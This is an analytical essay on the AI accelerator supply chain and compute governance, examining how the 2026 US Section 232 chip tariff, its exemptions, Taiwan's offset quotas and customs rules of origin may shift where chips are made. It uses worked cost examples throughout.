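# Chip Tariffs, the Relocation of Chipmaking and International Control of AI Compute

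## How AI chips are made and why governments use them to govern AI

Companies train and run large AI models on AI accelerators, processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them but does not manufacture them. A Taiwanese company makes the processors, two South Korean companies and an American one supply most of the memory, and a single Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Because so few companies are involved, governments have begun using control over AI chips and data centres to monitor, allocate or restrict AI development, an approach called compute governance. The United States limits which accelerators China may buy, and researchers have drafted treaties under which states would keep count of one another's chips.

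The United States is also trying to change where chips are made. It uses tariffs, and the threat of higher ones, to press chipmakers to build plants in the country, partly for economic reasons and partly in the name of national security. Compute governance depends on where the plants are and which government has authority over them. If the tariffs work, they will therefore affect how well export officials and treaty drafters can use chips to govern AI, but it is not obvious whether they will make this easier or harder.

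### One accelerator, from design to data centre

Making an AI accelerator starts with its design. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators to sell, while Google develops its own with help from Broadcom, and Amazon with help from Marvell and Alchip, according to the research group Epoch AI. All of these firms need electronic design automation, the specialised software for laying out billions of transistors. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain and found that three firms hold 74% of the market for this software.

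Estimates of Nvidia's lead depend on what is counted. Akimitsu credits one firm, evidently Nvidia, with about 86% of AI accelerators. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at a little over 60%. The gap probably comes from Google and Amazon, whose chips add to world capacity but mostly stay in their own data centres.

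Nvidia sends its design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies in factories called fabs. Machines there build circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by adding and etching away layer after layer. Each wafer holds many copies of the same circuit, which are cut apart into dies. Some dies are always faulty, and the share that works is called the yield. A fab's profits depend on its yield. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and 45 of them work, the yield is 75%, and sales of the 45 good dies have to cover the cost of all 60.

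A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, named in nanometres (nm), such as 5 nm or 3 nm. The number once matched the size of the chip's smallest features. It no longer does, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process. Leading-edge chips are logic chips made on the newest nodes, and they include the processors in AI accelerators.

Circuits this fine require lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated wafer to mark where the circuits will go. The newest nodes use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that builds EUV machines. More companies compete to make the tools that deposit, etch and inspect the layers, though Akimitsu puts the combined share of the five largest makers of wafer-fab equipment at 70%. Five firms supply 90% of the blank silicon wafers. The supply chain also depends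 on refined minerals. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, by Akimitsu's figures, and has already exploited this position by requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in 2023 and banning their sale to the United States in 2024.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates chip fabrication. It earned 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC of China, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those figures include older, cheaper processes, so they understate TSMC's share at the leading edge. Nodes of 7 nm and below brought in 74% of its wafer revenue in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and Stanford HAI finds that TSMC makes almost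 every leading AI chip.

Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic at 92%, but that number comes from a 2021 study and should be treated with some caution. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm chips to market in early 2026, before the first device with a TSMC 2 nm chip. But these were laptop and phone processors, so they are little evidence of who makes AI accelerators.

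An AI processor needs memory fast enough to keep it supplied with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and mounted beside the processor. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists three suppliers. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). SK Hynix's share had been 64% a year earlier. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment firm Bernstein estimate Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Whichever of them leads, these two South Korean companies hold more than four-fifths of the market. The Chinese memory maker CXMT does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM figures, but its share of the whole market for DRAM, the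 broader class of memory that includes HBM, rose from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026.

HBM has also become the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounted for 63% of what the four largest US designers spent on chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Logic dies accounted for 13–14%.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory dies into one finished accelerator. The main method is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which sets the dies side by side on a layer of very fine wiring. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of this stage at about 90%. In 2025, packaging and memory limited how many AI chips the world could make more than processor dies did. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM supply that year, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. They could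 in principle have outbid phone makers for more dies, but they were already buying nearly all the available packaging. Logic supply has since tightened, and TrendForce reports that TSMC had no spare 5/4 nm or 3 nm capacity in the second quarter of 2026.

Engineers test dies on the wafer and test the accelerator again after packaging. A bad die that passes the first test can ruin a package full of costly memory. Contract manufacturers then mount the accelerators on boards and build the boards into servers. In its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), Nvidia names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for assembly, testing and packaging, and describes its supply chain as "mainly concentrated in Asia".

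Most of the finished servers go to American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Ownership does not settle location, since an American company can install its chips abroad, but the two roughly agree here. In May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%, Epoch AI found. (GPUs, graphics processing units, are the most common kind of accelerator.)

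The table lists each firm under its home country, which is not always where its plants are.

| Stage | Main firms | Share | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US) | about 86% for the largest firm | Akimitsu |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (Germany) | 74% for the top three | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Akimitsu |
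| All wafer-fab equipment | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 70% for the top five | Akimitsu |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan) | 90% for the top five | Akimitsu |
| Foundry work, all nodes | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9%, 5.4% (second quarter of 2026) | TrendForce |
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC | 92% in Taiwan (2021 study) | Akimitsu |
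| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33%, 18% (second quarter of 2026) | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 90% | Akimitsu |
| Testing and server assembly | Hon Hai, Wistron (Taiwan), Fabrinet (Thailand) | no share; Nvidia's named contractors | *2026 Annual Report* |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (US) | 71% of AI compute (end of 2025) | Epoch AI |

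### Why governments reach for the hardware

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for governing AI through its hardware, though Tim Hwang had drawn attention to the idea in 2018. Developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute to build an AI model, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues rate only compute highly on all four properties that make an input governable.

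Compute is detectable because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because a government can stop a crate of chips from reaching a buyer, whereas anyone who has an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. It is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one is, and US export rules already sort chips by total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, and by features such as memory bandwidth. Outsiders can also make estimates from ordinary trade records. According to Kwon, Bernstein's analysts worked out their third-quarter estimates for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korean export statistics for the regions where two companies produce or package it, before either company had reported its results.

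The remaining property is that few firms make the hardware. Unlike the fact that chips are physical objects, this may not last, since nothing guarantees that one company will still make nearly all the advanced chips in twenty years. Sastry and colleagues treat concentration as something that strengthens the other three properties. When one foundry makes almost every leading AI chip, its production records come close to a full list of the chips that exist, and a government with authority over that foundry can cut off a buyer without having to act against dozens of sellers. If production were spread across twenty foundries in as many countries, a complete count would be much harder, even though each chip would be as easy to count as before.

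The paper concedes that this could change, and mentions an argument that chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV machines, though significantly less efficiently. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, goes further and argues that concentrated manufacturing makes controls built into the hardware practical for now, but that this period is already ending and the most useful controls still need years of development.

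Sastry and colleagues describe three ways to use compute to govern AI. Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI and on what scale, for instance through an international registry of AI chips or reports from cloud companies about very large training runs. Allocation means influencing who gets computing power, as when a government subsidises access for academic researchers or slows the overall pace of development. Enforcement means responding when someone breaks the rules. One of their more speculative ideas is a chip that several parties must jointly unlock before anyone can use it for a risky training run.

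The researchers disagree among themselves about which of these measures are desirable, and they warn that the measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever controls the chips. They also accept that hardware controls miss some dangers, since a narrow military model may need little compute.

### Export controls and monitoring agreements

A government can use these properties alone or with other governments. Export controls are unilateral, since a state can forbid certain sales or require a licence for them without the buyer's consent. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The rule also covered buyers outside China whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

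In a monitoring agreement, states agree to declare and check AI chips, the plants that make them or the data centres that use them. Under the scheme in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), members would track each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility, and would presume against any transfer outside the scheme. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would start by monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication, the steps that follow, and inputs such as EUV machines. Its commentary calls this feasible because the supply chain is so narrow, but notes that China is building its own. Ansari describes such international proposals as conceptual or, at most, in early negotiation.

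An export control needs authority over the seller or the technology, and by itself it yields little information about what happens after a sale. Ansari points out that US controls rely on officials being able to check how buyers use chips and catch shipments diverted through third countries, but the controls do not themselves make this possible. A monitoring agreement is meant to supply this information, but it needs the consent of the state that hosts the plant, and every member, including rivals, has to believe its count.

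## What the US chip tariff taxes, exempts and threatens

In addition to controlling chip exports, the United States has taxed imports of some AI chips since January 15, 2026. President Trump imposed the 25% duty a day earlier in Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The duty covers few chips, and most US buyers are exempt. The proclamation also contains a conditional plan for much broader chip tariffs, which Trump has not carried out but which has dominated bargaining with other governments since January.

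### The 25% duty

Trump acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports once the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. He needs no vote in Congress, and the law sets no maximum rate. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on his tariff powers under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The administration says this ruling does not affect Section 232, according to NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open* (2026).

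Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave Trump the finding on December 22, 2025. The United States consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it requires. Lutnick judged this too little for the country's weapons and for its critical infrastructure, from power grids to hospitals. His finding on AI chips is narrower. He concluded that they pose a threat when importing them "does not contribute to the buildout of the United States technology supply chain". The same chip can therefore be a threat or not depending on who will use it, and this is the basis for the exemptions.

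The duty is 25% of the value of covered goods from every country, on top of any ordinary customs duty. It replaces several of Trump's other tariffs on these goods. It covers items under three customs codes for data-processing machines and their parts, but only if they contain a logic chip whose speed and memory bandwidth fall within one of two narrow bands. An importer of a $30,000 accelerator in either band owes $7,500. The duty does not apply to chips faster than the upper band. If a server under those codes contains a covered chip, the importer can owe the duty on the server's full value.

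Trump also closed two ways around the duty. Importers who re-export goods can usually claim back the duty they paid, a refund called drawback, but not this one. This matters mostly for chips that only pass through the United States, especially those bound for China. Companies also cannot bring covered chips into a foreign trade zone, where goods can be stored or processed before they clear customs, and have them taxed as a different product when they leave.

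### Who does not have to pay

The proclamation exempts seven uses in the United States:

- data centres
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- startups
- consumer electronics outside data centres, including gaming, workstations and cars
- civil industry outside data centres, such as factory robots
- the public sector

Lutnick can add other uses if he decides that they strengthen the US technology supply chain.

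The exemption for US data centres covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new load dedicated to AI. A company that puts accelerators into a 40 MW site does not qualify, and nor, on a literal reading, does one that fills an existing building without drawing any new power. Such companies would need another exemption. The one for research and development might apply, since the annex to the proclamation defines the term broadly enough to cover any systematic study directed at greater knowledge of a subject. The startup exemption is limited to "emerging growth companies", a category from US securities law that excludes large businesses. On a plain reading, the duty falls mainly on smaller data centres that belong to established private companies, and on chips passing through the country.

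Each exempt use has its own customs heading, so an importer has to say which one applies. In principle this gives US customs a count of covered chips by use, the sort of record that compute governance needs. The record would be limited, though, because it leaves out every chip outside the two bands, and Trump left it to Lutnick to decide whether importers must certify how they will use the chips.

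Importers have paid very little duty. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026 "without meaningfully paying" the duty. A 25% charge on all of it would have been $35.8 billion. Hsiao credits the data-centre exemption, but that can only be part of the explanation, because many of these machines probably contained chips outside the two bands and would have owed nothing even without it. Hsiao gives the value of the imports but not the duty collected, so the exact receipts can't be worked out from this figure.

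### The plan for a broader tariff

Lutnick recommended two phases. In the first, the government would charge the narrow duty and negotiate with countries that could strengthen US chipmaking. In the second, after the talks end, it would tax semiconductors in general, at a rate he described only as "significant". An offset programme would give better terms to companies that invest in US chip production.

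Trump's own commitment is weaker. He "may consider" significant tariffs on chips, chipmaking machines and their derivative products, meaning goods made with them, depending on how the talks go. He gave Lutnick and the US Trade Representative 90 days, until April 14, to report on progress. The proclamation also mentions a 180-day mark, which fell on July 13. Section 232 allows the president to take other action if he has no agreement by then but sets no deadline for it, so nothing happened automatically when the date passed.

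### Taiwan's offset quotas

The fullest outline of an offset programme so far is in a memorandum of understanding with Taiwan, signed on January 15, 2026, the day the duty took effect. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* on the deal, Taiwanese semiconductor and technology companies will directly invest at least $250 billion in US chip, energy and AI capacity, and Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees (promises to repay lenders if a borrower cannot).

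These sums do not amount to $500 billion of chip plants. The direct investment includes energy projects, and a guarantee leads to construction only if a company takes out a loan. It also costs the guarantor little unless the company defaults. The guarantees may total less than $250 billion. Commerce gave that figure as a minimum, but NTD reports that a Federal Register notice in May described guarantees for credit lines of *up to* $250 billion.

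In return, Taiwan got 15% caps on several other tariffs and a promise of offset quotas under any future Section 232 duty on chips. These quotas let a firm that is building or running US capacity import a set quantity of chips free of the duty. During an approved construction period, the firm may import duty-free up to 2.5 times the capacity it plans to build, and it pays a preferential rate on anything above that. Once the project is complete, the quota is 1.5 times its new US capacity.

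Suppose a Taiwanese firm is building a US plant that will make 20,000 wafers a month. During construction it can import 2.5 × 20,000 = 50,000 wafers a month free of Section 232 duty. Once the plant is complete, the quota falls to 1.5 × 20,000 = 30,000. With the plant's own 20,000 wafers, the firm can still sell 50,000 a month in the United States duty-free, 40% of them American-made. This assumes that the firm also packages its US wafers in the United States, because chips sent to Taiwan for packaging come back as imports. The two multipliers seem designed to keep total duty-free supply constant while the US-made share rises from zero to 40%. A 50% share would require a final multiplier of 1.

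#### What happens when a plant is finished

The firm's duty-free supply stays at 50,000 wafers a month only if its new plant runs at full capacity from the first day, but a new plant's output climbs over months as the yield improves. If the plant makes 8,000 wafers a month at first, the duty-free supply drops to 38,000, and the firm would have to import the other 12,000 above its quota. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, says the rate on those imports is 15% or less. If each wafer is worth $20,000, the duty is at most $3,000 a wafer, or $36 million a month.

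So the firm has a reason to finish late. If the plant could sell its early output while it still counted as under construction, the firm would have 58,000 duty-free wafers a month instead of 38,000. The firm is unlikely to leave the plant idle to get them, because a $20 billion fab written off over five years loses about $330 million of value a month, far more than the duty. Arguing about when construction officially ends is cheaper. US officials have to approve the construction period, which gives them some control, but Commerce has not explained how they will decide when it is over.

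A firm could also start a second plant before finishing the first and so earn another construction quota. Commerce has also not settled whether quotas from different plants add up. If they do, this would reward continuous building, which may be what Washington wants.

#### What counts as capacity

The fact sheet does not specify whether capacity means wafers, finished chips or dollars of output. If the quota counts wafers of any kind, a firm building a US plant for 20,000 wafers a month on an old process, each worth $3,000, could import 50,000 leading-edge wafers a month during construction. At $20,000 each, those imports would be worth $1 billion. If the quota counts value, the plant's planned monthly output of $60 million would earn a monthly quota of $150 million, enough for 7,500 leading-edge wafers. Counting wafers would therefore let a firm protect its imports of AI processors by building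 a cheap plant for old chips.

It is also unclear who would use the quota. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, but other companies often build them into servers abroad and ship those to American customers. If the broader tariff covers servers, a quota in TSMC's name helps only if TSMC can transfer it to whoever imports them.

None of this has been tried, because the United States has not imposed a broad chip duty. NTD reports that in May the United States carried out the memorandum's terms on auto parts, wood products and aircraft components, while the two governments were still negotiating chip quotas company by company. Cheng said at the time that the United States had not yet imposed Section 232 tariffs on Taiwanese semiconductors. That was true of chips outside the January duty's two bands, but the duty covers goods from every country, including Taiwan.

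The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* describes a second, wider deal reached in February. It confirms that Taiwan will get preferential treatment on chips but adds no numbers. This deal had not entered into force by late May either.

CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026) reports that Cheng asked Washington to settle the quotas and exemption lists before imposing any chip tariff, and said that until they were settled, the later the tariff came, the better.

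### What has happened since July

Lutnick was due to update Trump by July 1 on the market for data-centre chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the duty. No update had been made public by August 27, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Lutnick may well have delivered it, since Trump had not asked for a public report. But Stan notes that companies planning US data centres are meanwhile relying on an exemption that might disappear, which one industry association estimates would cost $90 billion a year.

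In late August Politico reported that officials were considering a much wider tariff. One version would also tax goods that contain chips, such as laptops, games consoles and data-centre servers. Another would set separate rates and quotas for each country. The exemption for data centres might also end, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* (2026).

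Lutnick confirmed the outline on September 2, The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports. He said that companies that build in the United States would get relief and the rest should "expect to pay". He gave as a model the administration's tariffs on medicines, which spared companies that both made innovative drugs in America and accepted the government's "most-favoured-nation" terms. The next day South Korea's presidential office said that no details were final, according to The Korea Times' *Cheong Wa Dae says no details finalized after Lutnick's remarks* (2026).

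On November 25 the administration proposed another set of duties, this time under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair foreign trade practices. The proposal follows an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity that USTR (2026) opened in March. IndustryWeek's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026) reports that the duties would apply to 14 economies, at a rate of 20% for China, and could take effect as early as January.

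The US government accused semiconductor makers, among other industries, of overproduction, but its proposed duties exclude chips. According to 안 (2026), in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*, this is because Section 232 duties already apply to such goods, although in practice the US does not charge those duties on most chips. For Taiwan, the plan also exempts computers and servers, according to SETN's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*, and a hearing will follow in January 2027.

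Cheng said that as of November 26 the United States had still not announced a general chip rate. According to her account in 謝 (2026), *美國「232調查」 鄭麗君：無人機獲15%不疊加為全球最低*, Taiwan has secured no duty within the quota, a duty of 15% or less outside it, and exemptions for materials that companies need for their US plants. The 15% includes any ordinary duty.

If this ceiling protects every Taiwanese firm, including those that build nothing in the United States, it limits the threat, because a chipmaker that stays in Taiwan would face a tariff of at most 15% however high the general rate goes. But under Commerce's fact sheet, only companies that are building in the United States get the lower rate.

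### Terms for South Korea, Japan, the EU and China

Other chip-producing economies have weaker or simpler promises than Taiwan. In its August 2025 joint statement with the United States, the EU negotiated a flat tariff ceiling, and its companies do not have to build anything to benefit. South Korea's joint fact sheet of November 2025 ties its treatment to any later deal with a chip exporter at least as large, which in practice means Taiwan, so South Korea can argue for similar quotas but has none of its own. Japan's negotiators said in 2025 that they had been assured of the lowest rate given to anyone. Cheng's figures for the rates on polysilicon, the purified silicon from which companies make wafers, give a rough idea of how the United States treats each country when it sets a rate.

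| Economy | Chips | Polysilicon |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Under a broader Section 232 tariff: nothing within the quota, 15% or less above it | 15% |
| South Korea | Under a broader Section 232 tariff: terms no less favourable than a comparable exporter's | 15% |
| Japan | Under a broader Section 232 tariff: the lowest rate granted to any country | 15% |
| EU | Under a broader Section 232 tariff: at most 15% | 15% (Germany) |
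| China | Already 50% under Section 301, with a further rate due in June 2027 | 65% |

The November proposal also puts pressure on South Korea. Faisal (2026) reports in *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout* that the US Trade Representative proposed a 15% tariff on Korean goods and warned that the rate could rise to 25% if talks do not ease US worries about government-backed chip plants in South Korea. The main example was a cluster in the country's south-west, where Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won for a total of four fabs. President Lee Jae Myung replied that the world has too few chips, not too many.

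The proposal excludes semiconductors, so Korean exporters with no connection to chips would face tariffs because of a decision about where to build chip plants. Taiwan faces a similar fallback rate of up to 25%, according to SETN, but the reports do not link it to new fabs in the same way.

### A tariff in force and a tariff threatened

In December 2025 the Trade Representative set the further duty on Chinese chips at 0% for 18 months. It will rise on June 23, 2027, to a rate that officials need not announce until 30 days before. EY (2025) suggests that the delay was meant to protect the trade truce between Trump and Xi Jinping. Until the announcement, anyone signing a three-year supply contract has to guess the later rate.

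A company can add a duty in force to the price of each shipment, but the cost of a threatened duty depends on how likely the company thinks it is. In the earlier example, a firm has a quota of 50,000 wafers a month, worth $1 billion. The quota saves the firm nothing today, but it would save $150 million a month if the broader tariff arrived and the firm would otherwise pay 15%. A firm that sees a 40% chance of the tariff might value the quota at $60 million for each month the tariff could apply, and less if Washington kept postponing it.

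The tariff threat does not raise server prices, and US officials can trade it for promises of investment. But it raises no revenue, and companies may stop believing it if the government has to exempt every major firm.

The distinction between the tariff in force and the threatened one also affects who gets credit for new plants. On December 4 Trump and Lutnick attended the groundbreaking for TSMC's newest plant in Arizona. Lutnick credited the deal with Taiwan for the investment and said the US-made share of the cutting-edge chips Americans use would rise from under 2% to 40% and then 50%. China Money Network's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026) notes that neither man mentioned the CHIPS Act, the subsidy law signed by President Biden that is funding the plant. Lutnick may be right that the deal helped, but if so, the credit belongs to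 the threatened tariff, because TSMC's customers were paying almost nothing under the one in force.

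## Tariff-jumping investment: when a duty moves a factory

Tariff-jumping investment is building a plant inside a market to avoid a duty on goods imported into it. When TSMC raised its planned US investment from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025, Lutnick said the company was building to "avoid the tariffs" (Peng 2025, *Semiconductor Tariffs as Policy Whiplash*).

Companies also build abroad for reasons unrelated to tariffs, and the resulting plants look the same as those built to avoid a duty. One reason is subsidies, which make the plant cheaper, whereas a duty makes imports more expensive. TSMC had announced the first $65 billion of its Arizona investment, for three fabs, before Trump returned to office. Armstrong (2024), in *Billion Dollar Factories*, attributes that period's boom in US factory building partly to federal subsidies and partly to companies rearranging their supply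 chains after the COVID-19 pandemic.

Manufacturers also build plants abroad to be near customers. They typically export to a new market first, then open sales and service offices there, and often build a plant later, according to *New Perspectives on Foreign Direct Investment*. TSMC tried this in 1996, when it set up a fab called WaferTech in Washington State with three of its customers. Nobody subsidised the fab or pressed TSMC to build it. Production cost about 50% more than in Taiwan, and TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later called the project "a wasteful and ultimately futile exercise".

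Companies may also fear a war over Taiwan, and TSMC's customers want some of their chips made elsewhere. A plant in Japan or Germany would serve that purpose nearly as well as one in Arizona, but only a plant in the United States avoids a US duty.

Peng thinks TSMC made its US plans less because of tariffs than because its customers wanted a safer supply and it wanted to stay on good terms with a government that might bring an antitrust case. TSMC declined generous offers from Qatar and other Middle Eastern countries, where it had no major customers. Peng's article appeared in August 2025, five months before the January duty and the memorandum with Taiwan, so it does not consider what an offset quota would be worth.

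### One big plant or two smaller ones

A company that exports pays freight and duty on every unit. A second plant near its foreign customers avoids those charges, but the company has to buy another set of buildings and machines, and neither plant may be large enough to run cheaply. Economists call this the proximity-concentration trade-off. Lael Brainard tested it in 1997 on American multinationals and found that they relied more on production abroad, relative to exports, where freight costs and trade barriers were high, and less where large plants had a big cost advantage.

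In 2004 Elhanan Helpman, Marc Melitz and Stephen Yeaple explained why companies in the same industry differ in whether and how they sell abroad. Setting up a foreign plant costs every company about the same, but a more productive company can spread the cost over more sales. In their model the most productive companies build abroad, less productive ones export, and the least productive sell only at home.

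Without a duty, this trade-off strongly favours making advanced chips in one place. Flying an accelerator across the Pacific costs little compared with its price, while a fab is among the most expensive factories to build and loses money if it is not kept busy. A duty on the full value of each accelerator costs much more than freight, and could make it worthwhile to produce chips in the country that imposes it.

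### The condition for building

Suppose a company now supplies the United States from Taiwan. Ignoring every other motive, it gains by building a US plant if the duty it saves on each unit is greater than the extra cost of making that unit in the United States:

t × v > c + F / q

Here t is the duty rate, v is the value of one unit at the border, c is the extra running cost per unit, F is the extra fixed cost per year of having the US plant, and q is the number of units the plant makes in a year.

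This assumes that the duty is certain and that every unit would have to pay it. If p is the probability that the duty applies, and e is the share of sales that would escape it anyway, the condition becomes:

p × (1 − e) × t × v > c + F / q

Sales outside the United States count toward e, as exempt sales do, because the United States charges no duty on a chip sold in Germany, wherever it comes from.

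The $30,000 accelerator from the earlier example owes $7,500 under a 25% duty. Suppose it contains one large processor die, and a $20,000 wafer yields 45 good dies, so each costs $444. If making the die in Arizona costs 50% more, as it did at WaferTech, the extra cost c is $222. The 50% figure is thirty years old and comes from a much simpler fab, so it is only a rough guide.

The fixed cost is highest if the company has idle capacity in Taiwan, because the whole US plant is then an extra expense. A $20 billion fab written off over five years costs $4 billion a year. At 20,000 wafers a month it makes 10.8 million good dies a year, so the fixed cost is $370 a die. The total extra cost is $592 a die, about 8% of the duty. If the plant ran at a fifth of its capacity, the extra cost would be about $2,100, still far below the $7,500 duty.

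The company would build if the duty were certain and had no exemptions. Building would roughly break even if the company saw a 40% chance of the duty and expected 80% of its sales to be exempt, because it would then expect to pay the duty on 8% of its sales (0.4 × 0.2).

The January duty is certain, but Hsiao's import figures suggest that e is close to 1. The left side of the condition is therefore close to zero, and a company that moved production to Arizona today would save almost nothing.

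#### What the accelerator is worth at the border

The result depends heavily on v. US customs normally values goods at the price paid in the sale that brings them into the country. If a server maker buys accelerators from Nvidia abroad and ships finished servers to an American customer, that price includes Nvidia's profit. If Nvidia buys the packaged accelerators from its contractors and imports them itself, the value could be much closer to the manufacturing cost, partly because customs usually excludes design work done in the United States.

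If the $444 die is 13.5% of the component cost, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, the components cost about $3,290, and a 25% duty on them is $820. That is more than the extra cost of $592, so the company would still build if the duty were certain, but not if it saw only an even chance of paying it. At the 15% ceiling that Taiwan says it has secured, the duty would be $490, less than the extra cost. A tariff that looks large on a $30,000 accelerator may therefore be too small to move a fab if the importer can declare a low enough value.

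### When a chip counts as American

So far the example has assumed that a die made in Arizona avoids the duty. But TSMC might send the die to Taiwan, package it with memory there and ship the finished accelerator back. The rules of origin would then determine whether customs officials treat the accelerator as American.

Customs officials mainly use the substantial transformation test, which is whether a process turns an article into something with a new name, character or use. KPMG (2020) notes that they apply it to duties under both Section 301 and Section 232. For chips, they now usually find that fabrication, not packaging, is the substantial transformation.

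U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled in *The country of origin of System-on-Chip integrated circuits* (2025) that AMD's Ryzen and EPYC processors come from the country where their dies are fabricated, because the dies already contain all the essential circuitry when they leave the fab. AMD's contractors make the dies in the United States or Taiwan and join them together in China, Malaysia or Taiwan. Two weeks earlier, in *The country of origin of radio frequency (RF) front-end-modules* (2025), the agency had decided that GlobalFoundries chips fabricated in the United States and packaged in China remained American. It has also treated chips fabricated in South Korea and packaged in China or Taiwan as Korean.

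The agency used to take the opposite view. In *Country of origin marking requirements for integrated circuits* (1990), it considered Japanese wafers that Sharp sent to Korea, Hong Kong and the United States, where workers cut them into dies, wired the dies and sealed them in packages. It ruled that the finished chips were products of the country where this work took place, reasoning that a bare die was useless until it was assembled.

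The newer rulings do not settle the question of origin for AI accelerators. They concern Section 301 duties and the labels that importers must put on goods. None of the chips they cover carries high-bandwidth memory, and the AMD ruling does not consider a processor that combines American and Taiwanese dies. In the GlobalFoundries case, the agency called the die the dominant component. The processor is arguably the dominant component of an accelerator, but the accelerator's memory costs over four times as much. In January, the law firm White & Case warned in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) that negotiators had not yet fully addressed origin in the deals that would shape any broader tariff.

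Even if customs officials treated the accelerator as Taiwanese, the importer might not owe duty on the American die inside it. A long-standing provision lets importers deduct the value of US components assembled abroad, and the regulation reproduced by TariffLens, a tariff-information site, counts dies on a wafer scored in the United States as such components. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* keeps most provisions of this kind available under the January duty. But a $666 Arizona die would reduce the duty on a $30,000 accelerator by only $167.

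The table shows the duty a company would owe on one accelerator under each rule, assuming a 25% duty on imported dies, memory and accelerators, no exemptions or quotas, and no duty on American products that return from abroad. Epoch AI's cost shares imply about $2,070 of imported memory for each accelerator.

| Die made in | Accelerator packaged in | Duty if fabrication decides origin | Duty if packaging decides origin |
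|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Taiwan | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Arizona | Taiwan | $0 | $7,330 |
| Taiwan | United States | $630 | $630 |
| Arizona | United States | $520 | $520 |

If origin depends on where the die is fabricated, the company pays least by making dies in Arizona and packaging them in Taiwan. The Korean memory would then enter the United States duty-free as part of an American product, while a company that packaged the same accelerator in Arizona would owe $520 on the memory. If origin depends on where the chip is packaged, the Arizona fab saves almost nothing on its own.

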